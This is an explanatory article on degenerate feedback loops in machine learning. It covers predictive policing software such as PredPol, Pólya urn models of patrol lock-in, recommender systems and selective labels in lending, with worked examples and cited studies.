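# Degenerate feedback loops in recommender systems and predictive policing

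## How a system's choices decide what data it later sees

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs influence the data that its operators later use to retrain it. Such loops can arise in software that directs police patrols and in recommender systems, the programs that pick videos, news or products for a website's users. If the software sends no patrols to a street, or a recommender never shows a video, the system misses data that could have corrected it. Many forecasts have no such loop; a weather forecast, for example, does not affect where thermometers are placed. Researchers call a feedback loop degenerate when it narrows what the system observes or chooses, though Jiang and colleagues, in their work on recommenders, use the word more strictly, to mean that a user's interests move without bound from where they began.

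### What the two kinds of system take in and put out

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime will happen, for small areas and over short periods. The best-known program, PredPol, uses the type, location and time of past crimes, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. Its method comes from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate for its own area, much as a tremor raises the odds of aftershocks, and the increase fades with time, as Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). The program then produces a set of areas to patrol. In a Los Angeles trial that Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler describe in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol), officers got a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by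 500 feet, and were encouraged to patrol them whenever they had time to spare. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

The phrase "predictive policing" often covers both place-based and person-based prediction. Person-based programs make predictions about named individuals, such as whom to watch, who may become a victim, or who will reoffend after release from prison. PredPol is place-based and uses only incidents by area, with no demographic details or arrest profiles. A place-based program lacks data on crimes that happened where no officer went, while a program that predicts reoffending lacks data on how people who stayed in prison would have behaved if released.

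A recommender uses a user's past behavior, such as clicks and viewing time, to choose a short list of items to display. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simplify this to a single video in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. The input is the share of earlier recommendations of that kind that the user clicked, and the output is a predicted interest between 0 and 1. The platform displays the video if the prediction exceeds 0.5.

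### One full cycle of each

Both systems go round the same four steps: estimate, allocate, observe, retrain.

In an invented example, a city has two districts, A and B, with equal amounts of crime. An officer has a 50% chance of coming across an incident during a shift in either district. For historical reasons, the police file holds 60 incidents from A and 40 from B, so the program estimates that A has 60% of the city's crime. The department assigns 60 of its next 100 shifts to A and 40 to B, and officers observe about 30 incidents in A and 20 in B. These are discovered incidents, meaning crimes that entered the file because police were present. With them added, the file holds 90 incidents from A and 60 from B. The retrained program again estimates A's share at 60%, and nothing in the file shows that the true share is 50%. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis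 Group, 2016) describes this loop, in which earlier patrols shape the police's beliefs about where crime is, and those beliefs determine where they patrol next.

That is the mild version. In the use of PredPol that Ensign and colleagues describe, officers go each day to the areas with the highest predicted rate. If all 100 shifts go to A, officers find about 50 incidents there and none in B, and A's share of the file jumps to 73%. A round later it is 80%. This is a runaway loop, one that drives the share of attention given to one option far from what the true rates justify, and it started from an imbalance in old paperwork. (The Pólya urn, a random process in which drawing a ball of one colour adds more balls of that colour, gives the same cycle a mathematical form.)

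A user of a video recommender enjoys woodworking videos but has clicked on only one of the four it has shown her, perhaps because the other three were bad. The model therefore estimates her interest at, say, 0.3. That is below the threshold for recommending another woodworking video, so the platform shows her something else. Because she doesn't see the next woodworking video, she can neither click on it nor ignore it, and the platform gets no new data about her interest. Engineers retrain the model on the responses of users who did get the video, but her own record is still one in four, and the next day's list leaves out woodworking again.

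If she had instead clicked on three of the four by accident, the platform would have kept showing her woodworking, she would have ignored it, and the estimate of her interest would have fallen until the recommendations stopped. A recommender of this type therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates. The patrol program in the example doesn't correct even its overestimates, because it counts crimes without accounting for the number of shifts, so a night in A that turns up no crime leaves A's total unchanged.

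### What the loop needs

The harm depends on a system observing only some outcomes, allocating resources based on past records, and being retrained as if those records were a fair sample. If any of these conditions is missing, the feedback loop in the patrol example does not sustain itself.

Selective observation means that outcomes enter the data only, or mainly, for the places, items or cases that the system chose. Crimes that residents report by telephone avoid this problem, because a report from B enters the file whether or not an officer was there. If the program used reported incidents alone, A and B would add equal numbers each round and the old imbalance would gradually fade. Pagan and colleagues state the general rule that this kind of loop does not exist where every case joins the training data regardless of the decision. Brantingham and colleagues make a related objection to worries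 about real patrol software. They point out that most place-based programs use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, so any self-reinforcement would favour places where people call for help. That answer depends on how reliably people call. The mathematician Ursula Whitcher asks who is willing to call the police and who is afraid to. If the residents of B call half as often as those of A, a file of reported incidents will be lopsided even without a loop.

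The allocation rule uses current estimates to choose the next patrols, recommendations or labels. If a police department instead ignored its estimates and tossed a coin each shift to decide which of two districts to patrol, it would still discover no incidents in the other district during that shift. But the gaps in its data would no longer depend on the incidents already recorded, and they would even out between the districts over time.

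Retraining on records as if they were a fair sample is the easiest part of the feedback loop to overlook, because the error is a missing correction. With patrols still split 60 to 40, the correction is to divide each district's new incidents by its selection probability, the chance that the allocation rule picked it. Then 30 divided by 0.6 is 50, and 20 divided by 0.4 is also 50, the correct figure for both districts. Ensign and colleagues correct for selection by discarding records. If police go to a district 90% of the time, the program should drop 90% of the incidents they discover there.

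The table follows the invented city for three rounds. The correct share for A is 50%.

| How patrols and records work | A's share after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts in proportion to the file | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| All shifts to the district that leads the file | 73.3% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Shifts by coin toss | 56.7% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Shifts in proportion to the file, records divided by selection probability | 55.0% | 53.3% | 52.5% |

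These figures are averages that leave out random variation. The last row also does not show that weighting fails when every shift goes to the leading district. B's selection probability is then zero, and weighting cannot recover incidents that nobody recorded.

### Changing the record and changing the world

Crime in B and the user's taste for woodworking did not change; only the records of them became inaccurate. Other loops also change the facts being recorded, and discussions of feedback often conflate the two kinds. Pagan and colleagues distinguish them. In what they call an ML model feedback loop, the decision only determines which cases enter the training data. In other loops, the decision affects the person or the outcome. A news recommender can shift a reader's opinion through the articles it displays. A lender who thinks an applicant is risky may grant the loan at a higher interest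 rate, and the higher payments then make default more likely.

According to Brantingham and colleagues, the prevailing view in research on hot-spot policing is that the mere presence of police removes opportunities for crime, and that this effect lasts for some time after the officers leave and spreads into nearby areas.

This distinction determines what an outside check could find. If only the record has changed, a survey of households in A and B would find equal amounts of crime, showing that the program's estimate was wrong. If the facts have changed, the check may show that the model was right. The borrower on the punishing rate did default, as forecast, but the forecast helped cause the default. Patrols change both the record and the facts, with opposite effects on the count of incidents in A. An officer's presence raises the share of crimes that are recorded but reduces the number committed,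 and nobody can separate these effects from the count alone.

Some cases fit the distinction less neatly. The time a user spends on a video depends on what the platform showed her, so her profile can change while her interests do not, though this still counts as a change to the record. A speech recogniser that works poorly for non-native accents loses the speakers who have them. Its training data then come from native speakers, and it gets worse for everyone else. The system's decisions changed who used it, without changing anyone's accent or barring anyone from using it. Pagan and colleagues call this a sampling feedback loop.

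### The selective labels problem

Lending is a stark example of selective observation, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a general difficulty in which decision-makers' past choices determine which outcomes appear in the data. These outcomes are the labels that a model learns to predict. One of the paper's examples is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant.

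A bank scores a loan applicant, approves or refuses the loan, and some years later learns whether the people it approved paid the money back. It doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have done so. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembles the 2012 records of the American lending platform LendingClub: 390,644 applications, of which 53,367 became loans with a known outcome and 337,277 were rejected. About 86% of the applications therefore have no outcome label. Of the loans, 8,644 (about 16%) ended in default, but that rate describes only the people LendingClub approved and may be very different from the rate the rejected applicants would have had.

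*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the difference in symbols. Let X be the information in an applicant's file, Y = 1 default, and D = 1 approval. The bank wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that an applicant with features X will default. A model trained on past loans estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability of default among applicants with features X whom the bank approved.

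*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains when a repayment estimate based on a bank's approved applicants also holds for the applicants it refused. If the bank bases every decision only on the information in applicants' files, then approval is unrelated to repayment among applicants with identical files, and the estimate holds for both groups. Statisticians call the refused applicants' unobserved repayment labels missing at random. The estimate can fail when staff use information that is not in the file. Suppose an employee turns down applicants with a court judgment against them, and the file has no field for court judgments. The approved applicants are then better risks than refused applicants with the same file, and a model trained on the approved applicants will underestimate the risk of lending to the refused ones.

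Even in the favourable case, the bank may never have approved some kinds of applicant. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress this point because the usual statistical corrections assume that every case had some chance of getting a label. For a group with no labels, a model extrapolates from people who only partly resemble them. Its predictions may be right, but there is no way to check them with the available data.

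A lending model creates a feedback loop when it is trained on approved applicants, decides the next approvals, and is then retrained on the repayments from those loans. Selective labels can exist without a loop, because even a bank with one fixed archive of old decisions has repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approved.

### Why more data and a good score do not expose the error

Collecting more records reduces the error that comes from small numbers, but not the error that comes from looking in the wrong proportions. In the invented city, ten rounds of proportional patrols bring the file from 100 incidents to 600, and A's share is still 60%. Only the apparent certainty has changed, because a share computed from 600 incidents has a narrower margin of error than one computed from 100. Similarly, a million more approved borrowers would give a bank a very precise estimate of P(Y =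 1 | X, D = 1), but that estimate would still describe only approved borrowers.

Estimating the missing outcomes does not help much either. Lenders have long used reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have turned out and adding those estimates to the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that when the estimates come from a model trained on approved applicants, that model's errors can pass into the new labels.

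Testing a model on records held back from training is the standard safeguard, but it fails here because the same decisions selected both the held-back records and the training records. If a program predicts that 60% of incidents will be in A, and the department sends 60% of its shifts there, then 60% of next month's discovered incidents will be in A and the program will earn a nearly perfect score. Ensign and colleagues point out that PredPol predicts where incidents will enter the records, which is not the same as where crime will happen. In lending, a test set of approved applicants consists of the people an earlier model rated safest, and Kozodoi and colleagues note that it makes a scoring model look better than it will prove on all applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that a fairness check on approved applicants can misstate how a model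 treats the whole pool. Yet one response to selective labels, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), is to train and test on the labelled cases as if they were the whole population.

According to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), the core problem in judging a new system is that the data come from the decision process the system is meant to improve. The most direct way to see the resulting error is to have some outcomes that the process did not select. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on loans that a lender had approved at random. Few studies of lending have had anything similar, which is not surprising, since collecting such data means lending to people the lender would otherwise refuse.

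## Why patrols sent by past crime counts lock onto one area

In the invented city, A's share of the file followed an average path. Real patrols involve luck, because an officer can spend a night in a high-crime area and find nothing. Ensign and colleagues build a small model that includes this luck and prove where the patrols end up. Their model is a version of the Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball of one colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. According to *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010), Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the urn in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease, in which each infection makes the next more likely.

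### The urn and what it assumes

The model city has two areas, A and B, and one officer. An urn represents the police record, with n_A balls marked A and n_B marked B, one for each recorded incident. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area marked on it, and puts the ball back. It adds another ball with the same mark only if the officer discovers a crime there. Each area's chance of getting the officer is therefore its share of the recorded incidents. With 609 balls for A and 379 for B, the officer goes to A with probability 609/988, or 61.6%.

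Let λ_A be the chance that an officer who spends the day in A discovers a crime, and λ_B the same for B. In the model, these chances equal the true crime rates, so officers are equally suspicious in both areas and overlook nothing in either. This assumption is deliberately generous to the police. It rules out prejudiced officers, so if patrols are still misallocated, the feedback loop must be the cause.

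Ensign and colleagues also assume that crime rates never change, so patrols deter nobody, and that the record contains only a count of incidents. For now, a crime enters the record only if the officer discovers it. They judge the result against a proportional standard, under which A should get the share λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B) of patrols.

### Equal crime rates: the starting record decides

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, so each should get half the patrols. An officer is then equally likely to find nothing in either area, and days without a discovery slow the process but don't otherwise change it. Without those days, the process is the original Pólya urn.

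If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, the chance that the first three discovered incidents fall in the order A, A, B is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For the order B, A, A it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The probability of a sequence depends only on how many incidents fall in each area, not on their order. Pemantle (2007) uses this property in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* to derive the long-run behaviour. The incidents arrive as they would if a number p had been drawn at the outset from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting counts, and each incident had then fallen in A with probability p. A's share of the urn settles at p. The density of the Beta distribution at p is proportional to p^(n_A − 1) × (1 − p)^(n_B − 1).

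With one ball of each kind, this density is flat, so A's share is as likely to settle near 5% as near 50%. The result also explains why the error is hard to detect, since a statistician who has only the list of discovered incidents cannot distinguish this city from one in which A really has a share p of the crime.

The larger the starting counts, the less the long-run split of patrols depends on chance. With the counts that Ensign and colleagues use, 609 for A and 379 for B, A's long-run share has a mean of 61.6% and a 95% probability of falling between about 58.6% and 64.7%. Patrols that ought to split evenly will permanently favour A by roughly 62 to 38. With starting counts of 6 and 4, the mean would be 60%, but the standard deviation would be 15 percentage points, and B could easily end up with more patrols than A.

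Economists call this lock-in, and use the same urn model to explain how one of two equally good technologies can end up with most of a market. With equal rates, though, the loop on average keeps the old imbalance the same size, as proportional patrols did in the invented city.

### Unequal crime rates: one area takes everything, very slowly

Now let the rates differ. Write x for A's share of the balls and N for the total number. On any day, the officer goes to A and discovers a crime there with probability xλ_A, which raises x by about (1 − x)/N. With probability (1 − x)λ_B the officer goes to B and discovers a crime there, which lowers x by about x/N. Multiplying each change by its probability and adding them gives the average daily movement of A's share:

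x(1 − x)(λ_A − λ_B) / N

If A has more crime than B, this is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so the share drifts upwards and does not stop at the proportional value. It can settle only at 0 or 1, where the expression is zero, and 0 is unstable because any share slightly above it drifts away. Renlund proves that urns of this type converge to the stable point, and Ensign and colleagues rely on that theorem. Renlund's proof assumes that drawing a given colour always adds the same number of balls. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, cover the case in which the number is random, as it is when a patrol may find nothing. Here too, the share of the colour with the higher average addition approaches 1.

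In Ensign and colleagues' example, the crime discovery rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B. Allocating patrols in proportion to these rates would send 52.4% of them to B, but in the urn model B's share approaches 100% over time.

The limit does not specify how long this takes. On an average day, the number of A balls grows by a fraction λ_A/N and the number of B balls by a fraction λ_B/N, so whenever B's count grows by 11%, A's grows by about 10%. Over time, this makes n_A proportional to n_B raised to the power λ_A/λ_B, here 10/11. May and Flournoy prove that n_A divided by this power of n_B converges to a positive constant, whose value depends on chance and on the starting counts.

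If that constant is 1, then after a million discovered incidents the urn holds about 774,000 balls for B and 226,000 for A, so area A still gets over a fifth of the patrols. One officer making one patrol a day would need more than 25,000 years to discover that many incidents. For A's share to fall to 10%, B's count would have to reach 9 to the power 11, or about 31 billion.

Over any timescale that a police department would notice, an unlucky start matters more than the drift. Suppose A, the area with less crime, begins with the 609 recorded incidents and B with the 379. On the average path, A keeps more than half the patrols until the record holds roughly 140,000 incidents, though chance could easily halve or double that figure. After a million incidents, A's share is about 45%, already a little below the correct 47.6%, and it continues to fall.

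Lock-in is much quicker when the crime rates are far apart. If B has twice A's crime, A's count grows only as the square root of B's, and with the constant again at 1, A gets only 1% of patrols after 10,000 incidents instead of the correct 33%. So a city could see one area get all the patrols, as the proof predicts, only where the difference in crime is large. Between areas with similar crime, a department would in practice see the old record persist.

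### Adding the crimes that residents report

To include reported incidents, we let each discovered incident add one ball and each reported incident add r balls, and we assume that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. The table below, called the urn's replacement matrix, shows the average number of balls added in one day.

| Where the officer goes | Balls added for A | Balls added for B |
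|---|---|---|
| A | (1 + r)λ_A | rλ_B |
| B | rλ_A | (1 + r)λ_B |

Each area now gains balls even on days when the officer is elsewhere, so neither can fall to zero. The share comes to rest where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones. That condition is a quadratic equation in x:

(λ_A − λ_B)x² + (r(λ_A + λ_B) − (λ_A − λ_B))x − rλ_A = 0

Write D for λ_A − λ_B and S for λ_A + λ_B. The root that lies between 0 and 1 is

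x* = (D − rS + √((D − rS)² + 4rDλ_A)) / 2D

By Renlund's theorem A's share converges to this one value whatever the starting counts. The old record loses its hold in the long run.

Ensign and colleagues use daily averages of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents for two areas of Oakland, California. The busier area should get 3.69/6.51 of the patrols, or 56.7%. The formula gives the following limits for its share.

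| Weight of a reported incident, relative to a discovered one | Busier area's long-run share |
|---|---|
| 0 (discovered incidents only) | 100% |
| 0.1 | 78.9% |
| 0.5 | 62.9% |
| 1 | 59.9% |
| 2 | 58.3% |
| 10 | 57.0% |
| Reported incidents only | 56.7% |

Ensign and colleagues conclude that reported incidents can weaken the runaway loop but cannot entirely remove it. The table supports this, but it also shows that the remaining error can be small. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the busier area's share of patrols is about three percentage points too high, an error few departments could measure. The excess remains because a crime in the area the officer visits can enter the record twice, once as a discovery and once as a report. It becomes alarming only where reports add little to the record compared with discoveries, which may well be the case for offences with no victim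 who would call the police, such as drug possession.

When the two areas have equal crime, any positive weight on reports brings each area's long-run share to exactly 50%. Pemantle describes the same effect in Friedman's urn, a variant in which each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even an urn that adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other converges to an even split, but so slowly that the total number of balls would have to double about 500 times to halve the gap. Correction is fairly quick when reports and discoveries are weighted equally. If an urn starts with 609 balls of one colour and 379 of the other, the first colour's share falls from 61.6% to about 52.5%, on average, by the time the urn holds 10,000 balls.

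These results assume that residents of both areas report crime at the same rate. If residents of the quieter Oakland area reported only half of their incidents, the busier area's long-run share would be 75.5% with equal weights. Reports alone, without the feedback loop, would give 72.4%, so nearly all of the error comes from unequal reporting rather than from patrols.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that residents of A report every incident, residents of B report none, and reports and discoveries count equally. Drawing a B ball then adds balls for both areas, while drawing an A ball adds balls only for A. Such urns are called triangular, and *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) works out their long-run growth for any finite number of colours, including cases where the additions are random. For two areas, Renlund's theorem is enough to show that A eventually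 gets every patrol unless B has more than twice as much crime. If B has three times as much, the patrols split evenly. A department that added residents' reports to break the loop could therefore end up sending no patrols to the area with more crime.

### Counts of crime and rates per visit

Like the program in the invented city, the urn counts discoveries but doesn't adjust for the number of visits that produced them. Dividing discoveries by visits corrects this. Suppose the officer has discovered 100 crimes in 1,000 visits to A and 550 in 5,000 visits to B. Judged by the counts alone, B has 85% of the crime, but the discovery rates per visit are 10% in A and 11% in B.

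Even an urn that is locking in keeps producing the evidence for this correction. May and Flournoy show that the officer visits both areas infinitely often, although A's share of the visits tends to zero. The discovery rate per visit therefore converges to the true rate in each area. A department that logged its patrols, including those that found nothing, could recover the true rates from the same history that leads the counts astray. (Estimates for the neglected area would improve slowly, since visits there become rare.)

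If the department sends patrols in proportion to estimated rates, and no estimate is ever zero, the officer keeps returning to both areas. The estimates then converge, and A's share of patrols converges to the correct 10/21. A first visit that finds nothing could give an area an estimate of zero, and the area would then get no more visits. One way to prevent this is to start each area with an imaginary discovery.

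Using discovery rates instead of counts does not prevent lock-in if the department always sends the officer to the area with the higher estimated rate. Suppose a visit leads to a discovery 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, and the officer starts by visiting each area once. There is an 8.9% chance (0.10 × 0.89) of a discovery in A and none in B, which makes A's estimated rate 100% and B's zero. Later visits bring A's estimate down towards 10%, but it stays above zero because the first discovery remains in the record. B's estimate stays at zero because nobody goes back there, so after the first two visits the department sends every patrol to A, the area with less crime.

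The 8.9% covers only the quickest way to settle on A, the wrong area. In 80.1% of cases, neither first visit finds a crime. If the department then tosses a coin for each patrol until one discovers a crime, the first discovery fixes the choice, and it falls in A with probability 10/21. Including these cases, the chance of permanent lock-in on A is about 47%. A department that follows its best estimates in this way is therefore only slightly less likely to end up in the wrong area than one that picks an area by coin toss and stays there.

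Some rules fall between the weighted coin toss and always choosing the leader, because they favour the leader more than proportionally. Pemantle discusses one from economics, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to some power, greater than 1, of its current share. An even split is then unstable, and one option takes over, possibly the worse one. If patrols are allocated by the squares of the counts, 609 and 379, A gets 72% of them straight away. With discovery rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the tipping point is 11/21 of the record, or 52.4%, in A. A starts well above that, so it will almost certainly take all the patrols despite having less crime. Under the proportional coin toss, B would eventually have received most of them.

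May and Flournoy study the same urn as a way to assign patients in a clinical trial, where lock-in is ethically desirable. Each good response to a treatment adds balls for that treatment, so more and more patients get the better one. The researchers can still estimate how well both treatments work.

Whether lock-in on the higher-crime area is a fault depends on what patrols are for. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates patrols in Baltimore, scores systems partly by the proportion of crimes that the police detect. Lock-in on B does better by that measure in the urn model, where an officer who always goes to B discovers 11 crimes in 100 days, against about 10.5 under a proportional split. But it leaves A, which has nearly half the city's crime, with no patrols. The argument for proportional patrols therefore has to rest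 on fairness between areas, or on something the model omits, such as deterrence. Lock-in on A is a fault by either standard, because it detects fewer crimes and leaves the higher-crime area without patrols.

### The Oakland simulations and what two areas leave out

Ensign and colleagues also simulated their urn model on data from Oakland, which Lum and Isaac had studied earlier. They used 1,000 runs and a decay of 1%, which makes older incidents count for less. When patrols depended on discovered incidents, the simulations produced the same runaway behaviour as the theory.

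Letting old records decay weakens the hold of the starting counts, but it also keeps the total N small. The daily change in an area's share is divided by N, so each new discovery then shifts the patrols further. For example, the two areas start with 609 and 379 recorded incidents and have rates of 3.69 and 2.82 a day, and only discovered incidents are added to the record. With one patrol a day and no decay, the busier area's share rises on average from 61.6% to about 74% in seven years. If the record loses 1% of its weight each day, the average share passes 99% in about five years. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. Decay helps only if something other than the patrols, such as residents' reports, replenishes the record.

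Real cities have more than two areas, and *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* (2021) extends the mathematics to urns with any number of colours. The combined share of all colours below the top rate shrinks to zero as a power of the number of draws. The exponent is 1 minus the ratio of the highest lower rate to the top rate, so with rates of 11% and 10% it is again 1/11. Lock-in among many areas is therefore as slow as between two if several have nearly the highest crime rate. If some areas tie exactly for the highest rate, chance determines how the patrols are divided among them.

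The way software picks areas matters more. The urn model chooses areas at random in proportion to their recorded crime, so an area with 5% of the record still gets a patrol about every twenty days. Place-based programs, as in the Los Angeles trial, more often rank areas and send no patrols to those below a cutoff. *FairSense* (2025) simulates predictive policing this way, with extra police in the 50 map cells that have the highest predicted crime. This rule is closer to always choosing the area with the higher estimate than to choosing at random, so the urn model's slow timescales are no reason to expect ranked lists to lock onto an area slowly. PredPol's formula also differs from the basic urn model in that each crime raises the forecast only for a limited time, instead of counting permanently.

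The urn model also has only one officer, so it leaves out the effect of crowding. A patrol in the model discovers crime at the same rate however many others have gone to the same area. Forty officers in one neighbourhood would get in each other's way and come across the same incidents, so discoveries per officer would fall. That would slow the growth of the leading area's count and leave it short of a complete monopoly, although the counts could still be badly lopsided. The Baltimore simulation has many areas and, in one example, 40 officers over 300 days. Its maps for three algorithms show police spread more evenly across neighbourhoods on the first day than on the last. This fits the urn model's prediction that patrols become more concentrated, but comparing two days cannot show whether they were still concentrating or had already settled.

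Constant crime rates are probably the least realistic assumption. If patrols prevent crime, the rate falls in the area they visit most, which works against lock-in. If crime moves to the neglected area instead, the urn responds slowly because few patrols go there to discover it. The model also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate, which understates the risk of lock-in. If officers expected more crime in A and stopped more people there, λ_A would exceed λ_B even if the areas were identical. The urn would then send every patrol to A in the limit. Dividing discovered crime by the number of visits would not correct this, because the rate per visit would itself be wrong.

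## What simulations, trials and police records show about predictive policing

PredPol's formula determines how strongly, and for how long, one recorded crime attracts further patrols.

### PredPol's aftershock formula

PredPol began at the University of California, Los Angeles, where researchers had military grants to forecast casualties and insurgent activity in Iraq, according to Isaac's doctoral thesis, *Human in the Loop* (2018). They adapted the earthquake model to crime and turned the work into a company in January 2012. By 2015, almost sixty American cities used the software, according to Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023).

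The program divides a city into cells 500 feet square and computes a crime rate for each one. Brantingham and colleagues write the rate for cell n at time t as

λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here λ is the forecast, not the discovery rate of the urn model. The first term, μ_n, is the background rate, which is the forecast for the cell when it has had no recent incidents. The sum runs over the cell's past incidents, where t_i is the time of incident i and t − t_i is its age. Each incident initially adds θω to the forecast, and this addition decays at a rate set by ω. Summed over all future time, one incident adds θ, so θ is the expected number of further crimes that each crime sets off under the formula.

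In an invented example, the background rate is 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 a day. A burglary raises the cell's forecast from 0.02 to 0.05, or from one crime every 50 days to one every 20. Half of the increase is gone after a week, and about 5% remains after a month. The program ranks all the cells and sends the top few to the police. In the city Jabri studied, the 24 highest-ranked cells in each district became patrol boxes on every shift.

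The decay in PredPol's formula mostly affects the timing of a feedback loop and does little to prevent one. If incidents enter a cell's record at a steady rate of r a day, the sum in the formula averages θr. Fitting the background rate so that forecasts match the record on average makes it (1 − θ)r, so the two terms add up to r. Over time, the average forecast therefore equals the rate at which incidents enter the record, regardless of how much of that rate comes from crime and how much from police attention. If patrols permanently raise a cell's recorded incidents by a fifth, its average forecast also ends up a fifth higher.

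### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the published formula to drug crime in Oakland, California. (Isaac is the William Isaac of the thesis.) They chose drug crime because public-health surveys measure drug use without relying on the police.

"To Predict and Serve?" estimated the number of drug users in each grid square of Oakland by combining the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real ones. The estimated drug users were spread across the city, and their number varied mainly with how many people lived in each square. The drug arrests police recorded in 2010, however, clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug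 arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm forecast drug crime for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. The algorithm mostly flagged places already over-represented in police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across these groups.

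The survey estimates behind this comparison have weaknesses. People may lie about drug use, and national rates applied to local residents would miss a neighbourhood where use is unusually high. People also do not always use drugs at home, to which HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social events. None of these weaknesses seems large enough to explain a 200-fold gap.

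This part of the study measures skewed targeting but contains no feedback loop, because no officer followed the forecasts and the 2011 records were the same whichever squares the algorithm flagged. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac reran the year and increased the recorded crime in each flagged square by 20%, as if officers had looked harder there, then included the extra incidents in the data for later forecasts. The ratio of predicted crime in flagged squares to predicted crime elsewhere diverged from the ratio in the original run, and the algorithm became, in their words, "increasingly confident" that most crime was in the flagged squares.

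The test does produce a feedback loop, but the loop's strength depends on the assumed 20%. The added incidents did not cause officers to find more. A square that the algorithm flagged every day would record 1.2 times as much crime as before, so by the averaging argument above its forecast would settle about 20% higher. Squares near the cutoff could gain more, because the extra incidents might get them flagged more often. This amplification has a limit, unlike the urn's slow drift towards one area. A department that kept moving officers into the leading squares could exceed that limit, but the test does not simulate this.

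Police records from New York show how much enforcement can change the number of recorded offences of this kind. Isaac cites research by Golub and colleagues on arrests for possessing marijuana in public, which rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed strategy. Recorded arrests by the department's housing unit rose from zero to 3,769, while those by the transit unit fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. Marijuana smokers probably did not move from the subway to public housing on that scale, and a program trained on those arrests would have learned where the department had sent its officers.

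### If the records come from victims

PredPol's developers object that such programs mostly use crimes reported by the public, as theirs did in the Los Angeles trial, where it forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. This is a good reason not to treat the Oakland result as a finding about PredPol's usual product, but it does not cover everything the company sold or police did with the software. Isaac quotes emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the software could predict drug crime. He also quotes an account of a trial in Kent, England, where police fed nuisance crimes into the model in 2013.

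HRDAG replies more broadly that the Oakland file already included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and that any police data will reflect uneven recording, whether officers or residents cause it. This is true, but it does not show that a feedback loop exists. Uneven reporting by residents makes a forecast wrong, but the error can stay the same size for years. A loop requires the patrols to change what residents report.

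Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) examined the case without that loop in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using district-level survey data on how often residents are victims of crime and how often they report it to the police. They then ran common hot-spot models on the reported incidents alone. Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts with high or medium crime and high reporting, so some places got too many patrols and others too few.

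If one district has 100 burglaries and residents report 20% of them, while another has 60 and residents report 40%, police records show 20 burglaries in the first and 24 in the second. A program that picks the district with the most recorded burglaries then sends patrols to the safer one. The Bogotá result therefore supports only half of the developers' objection. Switching to victims' reports removes officers' own discoveries from the training data, but targeting can still be skewed. The skew may also harm different people, because under-reporting leaves a neighbourhood with too little policing, whereas drug arrests led to too much.

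Isaac cites an analysis of American victim surveys from 1973 to 2005, which found that victims had reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes to the police. Non-white victims and male victims were much less likely to report.

Patrols can also affect reporting, which would bring the loop back. In a study of 26 large American cities by the economist Steven Levitt, which Isaac also cites, a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% increase in the rate at which people reported household larcenies. If, as a rough guess, the same relation holds between neighbourhoods, and a department sends patrols in proportion to reports, a neighbourhood with twice the crime of another starts with twice the patrols. This raises its reporting by about 12%, which brings more patrols, and the increases shrink until the neighbourhood has about 2.3 times the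 other's patrols. A loop through victims' reports would therefore be a modest distortion at that strength.

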